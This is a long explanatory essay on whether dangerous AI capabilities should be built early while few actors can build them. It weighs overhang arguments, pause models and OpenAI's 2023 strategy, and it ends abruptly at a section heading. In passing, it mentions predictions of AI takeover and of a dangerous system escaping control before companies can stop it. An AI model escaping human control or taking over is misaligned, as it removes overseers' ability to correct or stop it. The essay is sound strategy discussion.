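# Should dangerous capabilities be developed early, while only a few actors can build them?

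## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

A dangerous AI capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks without human help or carrying out AI research faster than people can follow. Some AI developers and strategists argue that if such a capability is coming anyway, it should be developed early, while only a few organisations can build it, rather than delayed until protections exist. They say this would let safety researchers study the capability itself, let the few builders agree on rules among themselves, and avoid a sudden jump in progress after years of delay.

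OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a version of this argument in 2023. Much the same points came up again in the autumn of 2026, during a public quarrel over whether the leading AI companies should stop.

In this debate, an actor is any company, state or group able to build or use a given capability, and the few-actor period is the time during which only a few actors can build it. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors through falling costs, copying, theft or independent work, and it ends the few-actor period. One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which society can prepare. This buffer can differ from the few-actor period. For example, a company that offers its new model to everyone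 on the first day leaves no adaptation buffer, although it may still be the only company able to build such a model.

### Building and releasing

Development means building a capability, limited release means giving it to chosen users, and general release means offering it to everyone. Advocates often use an argument for one of these to support another. If safety researchers need a real dangerous system to study, that is a reason to develop one and perhaps to lend it to outside testers, but not to sell access to the public. If the public needs practice at living with AI, only general release provides that practice, and criminals get it too. An agreement among a few builders concerns who develops what, and general release adds users without adding builders, at least until somebody distils the released model.

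A company can also stop developing new capabilities while continuing to sell products. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a single leading lab halt its capability research and move the staff to safety and product work. The lab would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

### Six premises

The argument for early development rests on six claims.

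1. Someone will build the capability anyway.
2. The number of actors able to build it grows with time.
3. Safety researchers learn more from the real system than from its weaker precursors.
4. A few actors agree on restraint and norms more easily than many do.
5. Waiting stores up an overhang, meaning unused inputs, such as chips or algorithms, that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used them.
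6. Acting early does not itself end the few-actor period.

The argument for building early depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone will build the capability anyway. If that is false, not building it, or waiting until somebody knows how to do it safely, is better than building it early or late. The second is that acting early won't cut short the period when only a few actors can build it. If that is false, the early builder ends the period it meant to use, because its success shows rivals that the capability is possible, and perhaps how to build it, so many more actors can build it sooner.

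The argument also needs the number of actors to grow, because otherwise there would be no reason to hurry. If the same five companies were going to be the only possible builders for twenty years, they could study the system and negotiate over it in year twenty, after twenty years of preparation. Acting early must also make learning better, agreement easier or progress smoother. If it does none of these, it only brings the danger sooner. So the conclusion requires premises 1, 2 and 6, plus at least one of 3, 4 and 5.

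The overhang premise fits the argument slightly awkwardly. A sudden jump in capabilities is dangerous however many actors there are, so fear of an overhang could support steady progress on its own. It supports acting while there are few actors only if the jump would otherwise happen when there are many.

| Question | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Does waiting make later progress more sudden? | 5 (overhang) |
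| Is safety work worth more once the dangerous system exists? | 3 (learning) |
| What has early access to dangerous AI capabilities taught? | 3 (learning), on the record so far |
| Do few actors find restraint easier? | 4 (agreement) |
| What did the American nuclear monopoly achieve? | 4 (agreement), on a historical case |
| What did early biotechnology governance achieve? | 4 (agreement) and 1 (someone will build it anyway) |
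| How long does the few-actor period last, and can export controls extend it? | 2 (growing numbers) |
| Does acting early bring in more actors? | 6 (the period survives early action) |
| How can a sound case be told from an excuse? | 1 (someone will build it anyway), and whether advocates act on the rest |
| When does the argument hold, and what would settle the rest? | All six together |

Even if all six are true, hurrying has a downside, and its size depends on the kind of danger. State risk is danger that builds up with each month spent in a given situation. Step risk is danger that comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Hurrying shortens exposure to state risk, but it doesn't remove step risk and leaves less time to prepare for each step.

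*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the one-off risk of deploying a superintelligent system with the background extinction risk humanity runs every year. Suppose the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year as work on it continues, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Another year of waiting then adds 0.1 percentage points of background risk and removes a tenth of the deployment risk, so waiting lowers the total risk as long as the deployment risk is above about 1 percent. An actor that cares mainly about its own survival, or that of its ideals, faces a higher yearly risk than humanity does, so it will accept more deployment risk than is good for everyone else. Advocates of early development reject the model's assumption that waiting makes deployment safer. If each year adds more builders and makes the eventual jump in capability larger, deployment may become more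 dangerous, and waiting would then raise the total risk.

### OpenAI's statement and its reconstruction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the company's thinking in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Altman considered four scenarios, in which AGI comes soon or far in the future and takeoff is slow or fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to exceeding top human experts, though Altman described it more loosely as the period from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the combination of AGI soon and a slow takeoff was "the safest quadrant". *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in full.

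His reasons match three of the premises. Short timelines seemed to him "more amenable to coordination". They would also probably mean less of a compute overhang and therefore a slower takeoff, which would give people time to work out safety by experiment. He based that last point on experience: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models."

Much of the statement, though, defends release. OpenAI wanted to release successively stronger systems and learn from their use, while the public and regulators adjusted at low stakes. It favoured wide access, including some open-source publication, partly because that would decentralise power. This fits poorly with an argument that relies on there being few builders, since open publication can increase their number. But Altman said OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms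 shifted, and he expected that leading efforts would probably need to coordinate a slowdown "at critical junctures".

The promise to slow down later drew the sharpest criticism. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared it to an oil company that regrets nothing, plans to keep pumping, and expects to do an amazing job of everything at some unspecified later date. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion suspected that Altman was rationalizing what he already wanted to do. One thought ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse. Another asked why Altman, if he was worried about a compute overhang, was later raising money to manufacture more AI chips. These complaints are about OpenAI's conduct, and even if they are all fair, all six premises could still be true.

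In June 2023, two writers who held no position at OpenAI tried to make the strongest case they could for the argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither fully accepted it. In their version, a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one because regulation can keep up and each generation of models can help researchers make the next behave as its makers intend. Their version also includes the claims that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that people can survive a transition that comes soon and unfolds slowly. The writers said they understood the last claim least.

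The argument depends mostly on the claim that developing AGI early makes takeoff slower. They conceded that if takeoff would be just as slow later, later would be better, because there would be as many months during takeoff and more months before it. Long timelines with slow takeoff, they wrote, seem to "strictly dominate". In their account, early development is therefore worthwhile only if delay makes takeoff faster.

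They gave two reasons. The first was that coordination looked easier in 2023 than it would later. The frontier labs, meaning the companies training the most capable models, were few and Western. Most of them acknowledged the risk, and they needed so much computing power that they were easy to identify. More labs might appear as profits grew, entry became cheaper, or staff left to found their own. The second reason was overhang, which could build up through better chips, a rush of new capital, or a moratorium on large training runs.

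The argument then depends on how much more valuable time is during takeoff than before it. Suppose that hurrying removes *T* months before takeoff and adds *t* months during it, and that a month during takeoff is as valuable as *k* earlier months. Hurrying is worthwhile only if *kt* is greater than *T*. One reader who replied to the post guessed that a pause gains six months now and loses three later, which would make the two options equal at *k* = 2. Another guessed that time in takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research.

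Another reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since the technology mostly determines the speed, but still defended acceleration, using invented odds. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, acceleration by companies lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from the 50 percent guess, which already assumes the disputed claim that acceleration helps.

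The argument depends on three premises: that the number of labs able to build the capability will grow, that someone will build it anyway, and that acting early won't cut short the period when only a few can. The list of ways in which labs might multiply gives the first premise some support, but neither text gives much support to the other two. Altman wrote that society could not, and should not, stop AGI "forever", but the argument requires the stronger claim that nobody can delay it long enough to prepare. The 2023 reconstruction adds that if one lab declines to deploy a system, another may deploy something similar after a lag, but this concerns release rather than development. It says little about whether hurrying draws in rivals, beyond a footnote acknowledging that the overhang argument might fail if race dynamics intensify.

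### Neighbouring arguments

In an earlier piece for the research group AI Impacts, Asya Bergal described a world in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build it safely. She extrapolated from machine learning at the time, when large organisations did most of the frontier work but smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from a determined thief, and she noted that secrecy would make it harder for them to recruit in a field that prizes openness. If individuals also got much more computing power, the world could suddenly become vulnerable.

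This is the fullest early statement of why it is dangerous for more actors to become able to build AGI, and advocates of early development can use it. Bergal herself suggested information security and secrecy, which would lengthen the period when only a few actors can build AGI, without anyone having to start earlier. Her scenario also raises a problem for early development, because if unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, the first actor to build AGI may have only the unsafe kind.

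wolajacy (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from quite different premises in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026. wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk. In this account, AI progress is driven by slow improvements in chips and a surge of investment that depends on market mood. Because investors are easily scared off, a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress, and restarting would be hard.

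That worry contradicts the first premise, that the capability will come whatever anyone does. wolajacy fears that it may never come if people stop now. He or she also fears that a pause would lead to a slump from which progress is hard to restart, which is nearly the opposite of an overhang that leads to a sudden jump. Someone who urges speed can't consistently rely on both arguments.

Grace (2026) had taken the other side three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks a stopped effort is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about something so valuable. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligence built in a rush would kill everyone, also deny that the choice is between now and never. They say the alternative to rushing is taking the time to do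 the job properly.

The current proposal closest to the few-actor argument is what Alexander (2026) calls Plan C in *Against SURA*. (SURA is his label for the view that companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever their rivals do.) He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that is unattainable, Plan C says that the leading companies that take alignment seriously should pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, and spend that time on alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous but cannot think of a better one for that situation.

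The plan draws on the learning premise and the agreement premise, and it doesn't require companies to speed up before the pause. The time available for the pause is the catch-up time, which is how long a rival would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. This may differ from the lead, which is how many months ago the leader was where its nearest rival is now. A rival that can copy the leader may need less time than the lead, and one short of chips may need more.

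Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that many of the good outcomes may have to come from something like Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

### The case for delay

Many who want delay accept some of the same premises. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* takes a strong view of how quickly more actors will gain dangerous capabilities, predicting very little time between the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and its proliferation. It therefore calls for a long pause on large training runs. If the period when only a few actors can build such systems will be short, preparation has to happen before it begins. Supporters of delay and supporters of early development disagree about how much of that preparation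 researchers can do without the real system to study.

The agreement premise also supports a pause. If a handful of companies can settle norms more easily than fifty, they can also agree more easily to stop, so the best time to ask them is while the field is small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

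Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had just called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei does favour pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, and by mid-September Altman had agreed with his call for a slowdown, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, went further in November. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he predicted a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and asked for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

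A plan to build now and stop later also assumes that stopping will still be possible. *Stop AI now* describes many people in AI safety as content to let companies build until the danger is clearer. It doubts that the heads of those companies will be able to stop at the critical moment, and says a dangerous system may already have escaped control by then. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes the idea that the world can pause only a limited number of times and should save those pauses for later. It argues that stopping takes time, during which the danger keeps growing, and that one pause would make a second more likely.

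Some forecasters also disagree with Altman and expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* says that takeoff would probably be slower if AI research became fully automated only by the end of 2045 than if it did so earlier, and that the AI safety community would have 20 more years to prepare. This is weaker evidence against Altman than it looks, because AI may arrive in 2045 for different reasons. It may have been hard to build even with researchers working on it throughout, in which case one would expect a gradual takeoff. Or everyone may have stopped for most of that time while chips went on improving. Altman's worry about overhang concerns a long pause like this, so a forecast that assumes continuous research does not settle it.

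In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) makes the basic case for delay, which is that "safety progress takes time." He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he wants governments and companies at least to build the option of stopping in case the evidence gets worse. He acknowledges that international restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian regimes gain ground, and that it could leave an overhang for a society that has not adapted to what comes out of it. He worries particularly about algorithms, which are harder to monitor than chips. As they improve, any computing power outside the restraint can do more, which could limit how long a pause would hold.

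## Does waiting make later progress more sudden?

The overhang premise concerns what happens to chips, algorithms and money while developers hold back from combining them.

Suppose governments forbid anyone to train a model larger than today's largest. The strongest model stays the same, while chip makers keep selling faster chips, researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, and companies keep earning money to spend on training. When the ban ends, the first developer to train a larger model can use several years of improvements in a single run, so a gain that would have come in small steps comes all at once. If the new model can do AI research, far more chips are also available to run it from the first day than there would have been earlier, so takeoff goes faster.

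These inputs build up in different ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone has the software. When one such system arrives, many others probably will too. An algorithm overhang is a stock of better methods that developers have not yet found, or have found but not yet used at full scale. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI might use one up. Systems that do AI research could improve the software, and their successors could improve it further, without waiting for new chips. An investment overhang is money that developers could spend on training but don't. A company can triple its budget quickly, but building the data centre takes longer.

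The rules of a pause determine which of these grow. A cap on the largest training runs lets all three grow. A ban on AI research would hold back algorithmic progress but not chip production, and only limits on chip production would stop the hardware overhang at its source.

### The original argument

The idea goes back at least to 2010, when Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented it in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The paper started from a forecast by several AI researchers that computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two more decades.

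Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is late but smooth. The singularity here is the point at which human-level AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI appears when some project can only just afford a machine to run it. That leaves little computing power for more copies, so later progress can go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing insight. Whoever finds it can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version.

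This supports early development less than it first seems to. Shulman and Sandberg compared worlds where AI software is easy to invent with worlds where it is hard, and nobody can choose which kind we live in. A pause resembles a world where software is hard to invent only to the extent that it delays software while hardware improves.

Neural networks also weaken the claim about early arrival, because training one takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it. A developer that has just trained one on the largest cluster it could afford can use the same cluster to run a great many copies, a point central to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. An early AI of this kind would therefore have plenty of spare hardware, whereas Sandberg expected an early AI to have hardly any.

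Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also describes a content overhang, in which an AI that reached human level and could read very fast might learn an enormous amount from the internet in a short time. Readers objected that its developers would already have fed it most of the internet on the way to human level, and this has proved true of language models. The objection applies to other overhangs too. Competing developers rarely leave a cheap and useful input unused for long, so a large overhang needs a special cause, such as a missing insight or a legal ban.

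If a late, sharp singularity looked likely, Sandberg thought people might try to remove the software obstacles early, or work on copying human brains into computers. He also suggested preparing institutions to limit arms races, and perhaps slowing the improvement of chips, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

### What chess programs show

In chess, an algorithm overhang can be measured in hindsight because programs from different decades can play each other. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its algorithms were simple by later standards, and it relied on 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke tested how weak a computer could have matched Kasparov if it ran modern software.

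The experiment estimated how well Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, would have played on old computers, without running it on them. Stockfish played about 10,000 matches against older programs and against versions of itself limited to examining fewer positions. hippke then used old benchmarks to work out which year's computers could have examined a given number of positions. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, with the computing power of a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. An ordinary desktop was therefore fast enough to play at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue's victory, and only the software was missing. At its widest, the gap was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

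A year later, hippke (2021) ran the comparison the other way in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good home computers became about 8 times faster in those years. This faster hardware closed 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on how one measures it, and better algorithms accounted for the rest.

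Over a longer period, hardware accounted for even less of the progress. Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a modern server. It drew 18 and lost the rest. Rebel's rating on a 1994 computer was 1,215 points below Stockfish's on a 2020 machine. Running Rebel with about 200 times as much computing power raised its rating by 274 points, or 23 percent of the difference.

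These experiments show that a large algorithm overhang can exist without anyone noticing, but they don't show a sudden jump. Programmers took more than twenty years to find the improvements that would have made a 1994 desktop a chess champion. They did it mostly by accumulating small tricks, and chess programs improved fairly steadily all that time. An overhang produces a jump only if the missing input arrives quickly. It might arrive quickly when a ban on large training runs ends, because developers would need only permission, but it might not if it is a new idea that takes a long search to find.

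The results for Rebel also suggest that old software can make poor use of new hardware. If that holds for AI, a pause that froze algorithms would build up less potential capability than the growth in chips implies. But chess is a limited guide to AI. hippke kept memory constant, which makes the old machines look better than they were, and found that slow hardware weakened a neural-network chess program more than it weakened Stockfish. Current AI relies heavily on large networks, some of which may not fit on an old machine at all. Some of the world's older chips may therefore be useless to a new system, which would make the hardware overhang smaller.

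### How much a halt could compress takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that can be used to calculate the effect of a halt (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). It covers one leading lab during takeoff, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. The lab's total computing power (compute) doubles every 6 months. The speed of research rises with the square root of the compute the lab gives it, and also as the models improve. With no delay, takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes such numbers as judgments.

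Suppose the lab halts capability research at the start of takeoff and later resumes with its usual share of compute. The halt doesn't change how much research is needed to get from the start of takeoff to the end. Models at a given level of capability speed up research by the same factor whenever the lab reaches that level, so the only difference is how much compute the lab has.

Because compute doubles every 6 months, its square root doubles every 12. Measured in months of work at the starting speed, the research that fits into an undelayed takeoff comes to

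(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 31.7 months.

After a 24-month halt the lab begins four times as fast. At that constant speed it would need 31.7 ÷ 4, or about 7.9 months. Compute keeps growing while the lab works, which reduces this to about 6.5. For a halt of *h* months, the length of the takeoff that follows is

*T* = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^1.5 − 1) ÷ 2^(*h*/12)).

The table applies this formula to halts of different lengths. Its values are calculated from Gan's equations. Gan reports only that a 12-month halt at the start delays the end of takeoff by 5.2 months, which agrees with the third row. The last column shows how many early months one late month must be worth for the halt to do harm.

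| Length of halt (months) | Takeoff afterwards (months) | Late months lost | Break-even value of a late month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 3.5 |

A two-year halt gains 24 months before takeoff and loses about 11.5 months during it, so it backfires only if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 2.1 months before it. One reader of the 2023 reconstruction guessed a ratio close to that. Another reader, who valued time during takeoff ten times as highly as time before it, would reject every halt in the table.

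Longer halts have a higher break-even value because they can never remove more than the 18 months that takeoff would have lasted, while the early months they add keep accumulating. But this way of counting probably makes the longest halts look better than they are, because it values every late month equally. Losing the last remaining month of a takeoff is likely to be worse than going from 18 months to 17. Few people would feel safe with a one-month takeoff, even after five years of preparation.

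The early months in the calculation are also unusually useful. The lab halts when it already has an AI that automates software engineering, so its safety researchers can study and use that system. A pause in 2023 would have given them only weaker models. The low value of early months is therefore a stronger objection to pausing long before takeoff than to pausing just before it, as Alexander's Plan C would.

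A faster takeoff need not be more dangerous if most of the danger comes from the time the lab spends operating powerful models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month halt at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab later passes more quickly through the most dangerous levels. This result holds only if the danger of each advance does not depend on how fast the lab makes it, and people who fear an overhang believe that it does.

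### Restarting slowly

In the calculation so far, the lab returns to full effort as soon as the halt ends, but it could restart at a lower level. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that normally gives half its compute to capability research can do the same amount of research a year later with one eighth of its compute. If it keeps to that share, it follows the original path exactly one year late, and takeoff again lasts 18 months. Gan calls this the replay identity. The rest of the compute can go to customers or safety research.

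In the model, the overhang speeds up takeoff only if the lab chooses to use it. Halting and then restarting slowly gains early months without losing any later ones, so there is no break-even value to calculate.

Keeping to the slow path gets harder as the halt gets longer. After two years, the lab would have to limit capability research to one thirty-second of its compute, or about 3 percent. Quietly moving another 3 percent into capability research would double the compute used for it and make progress about 40 percent faster. Gan assumes that the lab obeys its rule, but acknowledges that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than training is from serving customers. An inspector would have to notice a small transfer between two similar-looking activities.

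A rival may also refuse to wait. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a follower who would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of a pause would need only 5.7 months two years into it, because the follower's compute has been growing too. A single lab, or a group of labs with a reliable agreement, can choose to restart slowly, but labs that distrust one another may each restart quickly for fear that the others will.

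### Would a pause store up that much?

In the 2023 debate over a moratorium, opponents of a pause argued that governments would manage neither the halt nor the restart well. They expected any realistic pause to cover AI software but not hardware, because the same kinds of chips are used in video games, consumer electronics and scientific computing. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing power a given sum could buy in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. Existing models would also get stronger, because cheaper computing would let them generate more ideas and check more of their own work.

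These opponents also did not think that lifting the pause gradually would solve the problem. The number of chips that developers could legally use would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. They also doubted that governments would design a careful phase-out, since the issue might have become partisan by then. And as chips got cheaper, more people could break the rules.

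Defenders of a pause replied that the inputs to AI progress depend on one another. Chip makers invest in new designs and factories because they expect customers, above all AI developers, to buy the chips. If a pause cut demand, chip makers would invest less, investors would put less money into research, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missing work would have to be done in sequence after the pause, so progress would not immediately catch up to where it would have been without one.

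The two camps disagreed about how strongly chip makers respond to demand. Defenders of a pause pointed to the chip shortage of the time, arguing that manufacturers too cautious to meet demand during a boom would surely be more cautious during a pause. Opponents thought the shortage showed physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, so lower demand would make less difference. They added that people would still want chips to run existing models. A ban on the largest training runs would barely reduce that demand, while a ban on new AI products would reduce it a lot.

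How much this matters depends on where the growth in compute comes from. In Gan's model, compute doubles every 6 months, so it grows 64-fold in three years. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, better chips account for only about a 2.3-fold increase over that time. Most of the rest would have to come from buying many more chips, which buyers can choose to stop doing.

Putting slower growth into Gan's equations changes the result considerably. If compute doubles every 12 months during a two-year halt and every 6 months afterwards, takeoff lasts 11.2 months instead of 6.5, and a late month must be worth about 3.6 early ones for the halt to backfire. If the lab only replaces its old chips with better ones at the same cost, takeoff lasts about 15 months and a late month must be worth about 8 early ones. These are rough calculations, but they suggest that the overhang problem is much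 smaller if a pause reduces spending on chips.

The effect of a pause on algorithms is harder to predict. A ban on large training runs also slows the discovery of better algorithms if researchers can properly test new methods only in such runs. If they can learn enough from small experiments, algorithms keep improving and the overhang grows. Opponents of a pause noted that hobbyists had found many ways to run language models faster on their own computers. Chess offers some support for each view. Modern chess software would have run well on a 1994 desktop, but its programmers improved it by playing many test games on computers far faster than any a hobbyist owned in 1994.

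In 2010, Sandberg doubted that more people or faster machines would speed up algorithmic progress much. He thought ten thousand researchers working for one year probably could not match one thousand working for ten, since each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before. Forethought's scenario, in which AI improves itself on existing chips, requires algorithms to advance quickly without more hardware. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, a square-root relationship, which lies between the extremes.

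If research does depend heavily on compute, a ban on large experiments holds back progress in algorithms, but it also makes the compute that has built up more useful when the ban ends. In Gan's equations, takeoff after a two-year halt would last about 3 months if research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, and about 10 months if it rose only with the fourth root of compute. These figures leave out any progress in algorithms during the halt, which would shorten takeoff further.

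A pause can also include chips. One suggestion from the 2023 debate was to delay chip factories instead of training runs, because the shortage left by a factory that opens five years late takes much longer to make up than lost time on software. That would limit the hardware overhang directly, though it is politically harder because many other industries need chips. Alternatively, a cap on training could stay in place until AGI arrived by other means, such as better algorithms or more computing power for running existing models, so the sudden release that opponents feared would never happen.

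Defenders of a pause also questioned how fast developers could use up an overhang. Many people who worry about overhangs already expect takeoff to last only a year or two. A pause would shorten that period only if developers could use the inputs that built up during it in less time than that. This argument has some force for money, which developers must turn into buildings and chips before they can train anything with it. It has less force for chips already serving customers in data centres, because a company can switch those to research very quickly.

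### Does hurrying use up the overhang?

The most common way to speed up AI development is to spend more on training. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* casts doubt on whether this uses up the inputs to progress as they appear, as advocates of early development believe. In the model, capability depends on the money spent, the computing power each dollar buys, and the capability software gets from each unit of computing power. Takeoff begins when their combined contribution reaches a fixed level. A developer that reaches this level sooner by spending more has relied less on better chips and software, so both still have more room to improve when takeoff begins.

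Larger training runs also need larger clusters, which can run more copies of the finished model. More copies find the remaining software improvements faster. When the investment overhang shrinks three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 in the model's units. Without the effect of extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Several of the inputs are arbitrary, and according to the post, readers should look at the direction of the change and ignore the absolute numbers.

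The result holds only if AGI comes soon. If developers would reach their spending limit before takeoff anyway, spending more now doesn't affect the speed of takeoff, and researchers get longer to study capable models. One commenter objected that the model treats the amount of unspent money as fixed, when it has been doubling every couple of years. On that view, spending quickly gives this amount less time to grow, and the model underestimates the benefit.

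Altman has been criticized for warning of a compute overhang and then raising money to make more chips. While development continues, a developer that buys record amounts of computing power can fairly answer that chips in use are not an overhang and that its training runs leave little hardware idle. But its orders also fund new chip factories, which could keep producing during a later pause, and its clusters can run many copies of a model once it is ready. The more it buys, the larger the overhang would be in any future pause, so it cannot treat that overhang as a given that rules out pausing.

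Under this model, a developer worried mainly about a sudden takeoff should work on software efficiency instead of scale. In particular, it could build scaffolding, meaning programs that combine many runs of an AI model to do harder tasks. Scaffolding would reveal a dangerous capability while it was still too expensive for anyone to run thousands of copies. But more efficient software also lets people with fewer chips build the same capability, which would shorten the period the developer hoped to use, when only a few actors can build it.

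## Is safety work worth more once the dangerous system exists?

In Gan's equations, a two-year halt before takeoff backfires only if a month of safety work during takeoff is worth more than about two earlier months. The learning premise is one reason it might be. Safety researchers have to guess a dangerous system's behaviour from weaker ones until it exists, and can then test it, change it and test it again.

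### A surge of progress, then a long tail

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) builds this idea into a model of when to launch AGI. The first phase lasts until a developer has an AGI it could deploy. During this phase, researchers work on theory and precursor systems, and in most of his scenarios they remove 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year. In the second phase, the developer has the system but delays deploying it. Researchers can then run it under controlled conditions, look for failures, and use it to speed up their work.

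Bostrom expects the easiest discoveries to come first, so he splits the second phase into four parts. For 3.6 months, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year. The rate then drops to 25 percent for one year, to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent from then on. The first 16 months of study cut the risk by 48 percent, while the next five years, at 5 percent a year, cut what remains by only 23 percent. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea and did not derive them from measurements.

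Waiting does harm in the model because people keep dying. Bostrom counts only people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because it would cure ageing. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 97 percent.

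If waiting makes the launch safer, the calculation changes. Suppose the risk falls at a steady continuous rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

With a death rate of 1 in 40 and safety progress of 10 percent a year, this is about 19 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* used nearly the same arithmetic and arrived at about 1 percent. The results differ because the harm from a year's delay is a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction in the older model and a 2.5 percent chance that any given person dies in Bostrom's.

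The two-phase version also discounts future years by 3 percent annually, treats a year of life after a successful launch as twice as good as a year before it, and adds some risk aversion. The table gives selected results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for the case where AGI would normally arrive in five years and safety work before then removes 5 percent of the risk each year. In the second column nobody can change the arrival date, while in the third the decision-maker can bring it forward, even to today. The last column is derived from Bostrom's rates.

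| Risk if launched today | Best pause if AGI arrives in five years | Best launch date if AGI can arrive sooner | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | now | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | in 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 9.4 months | in 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | in 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 2.2 years | in 7.2 years | 31% |
| 95% | 5.0 years | in 10 years | 32% |

When the starting risk is 50 percent or less, the best plan is to skip the first phase and then pause for at most 16 months, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At 80 percent or more, the best launch date is later than the default date. But if AGI is 20 years away, launching before the default date is best at every starting risk he considers, including 99 percent.

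### What hurrying adds

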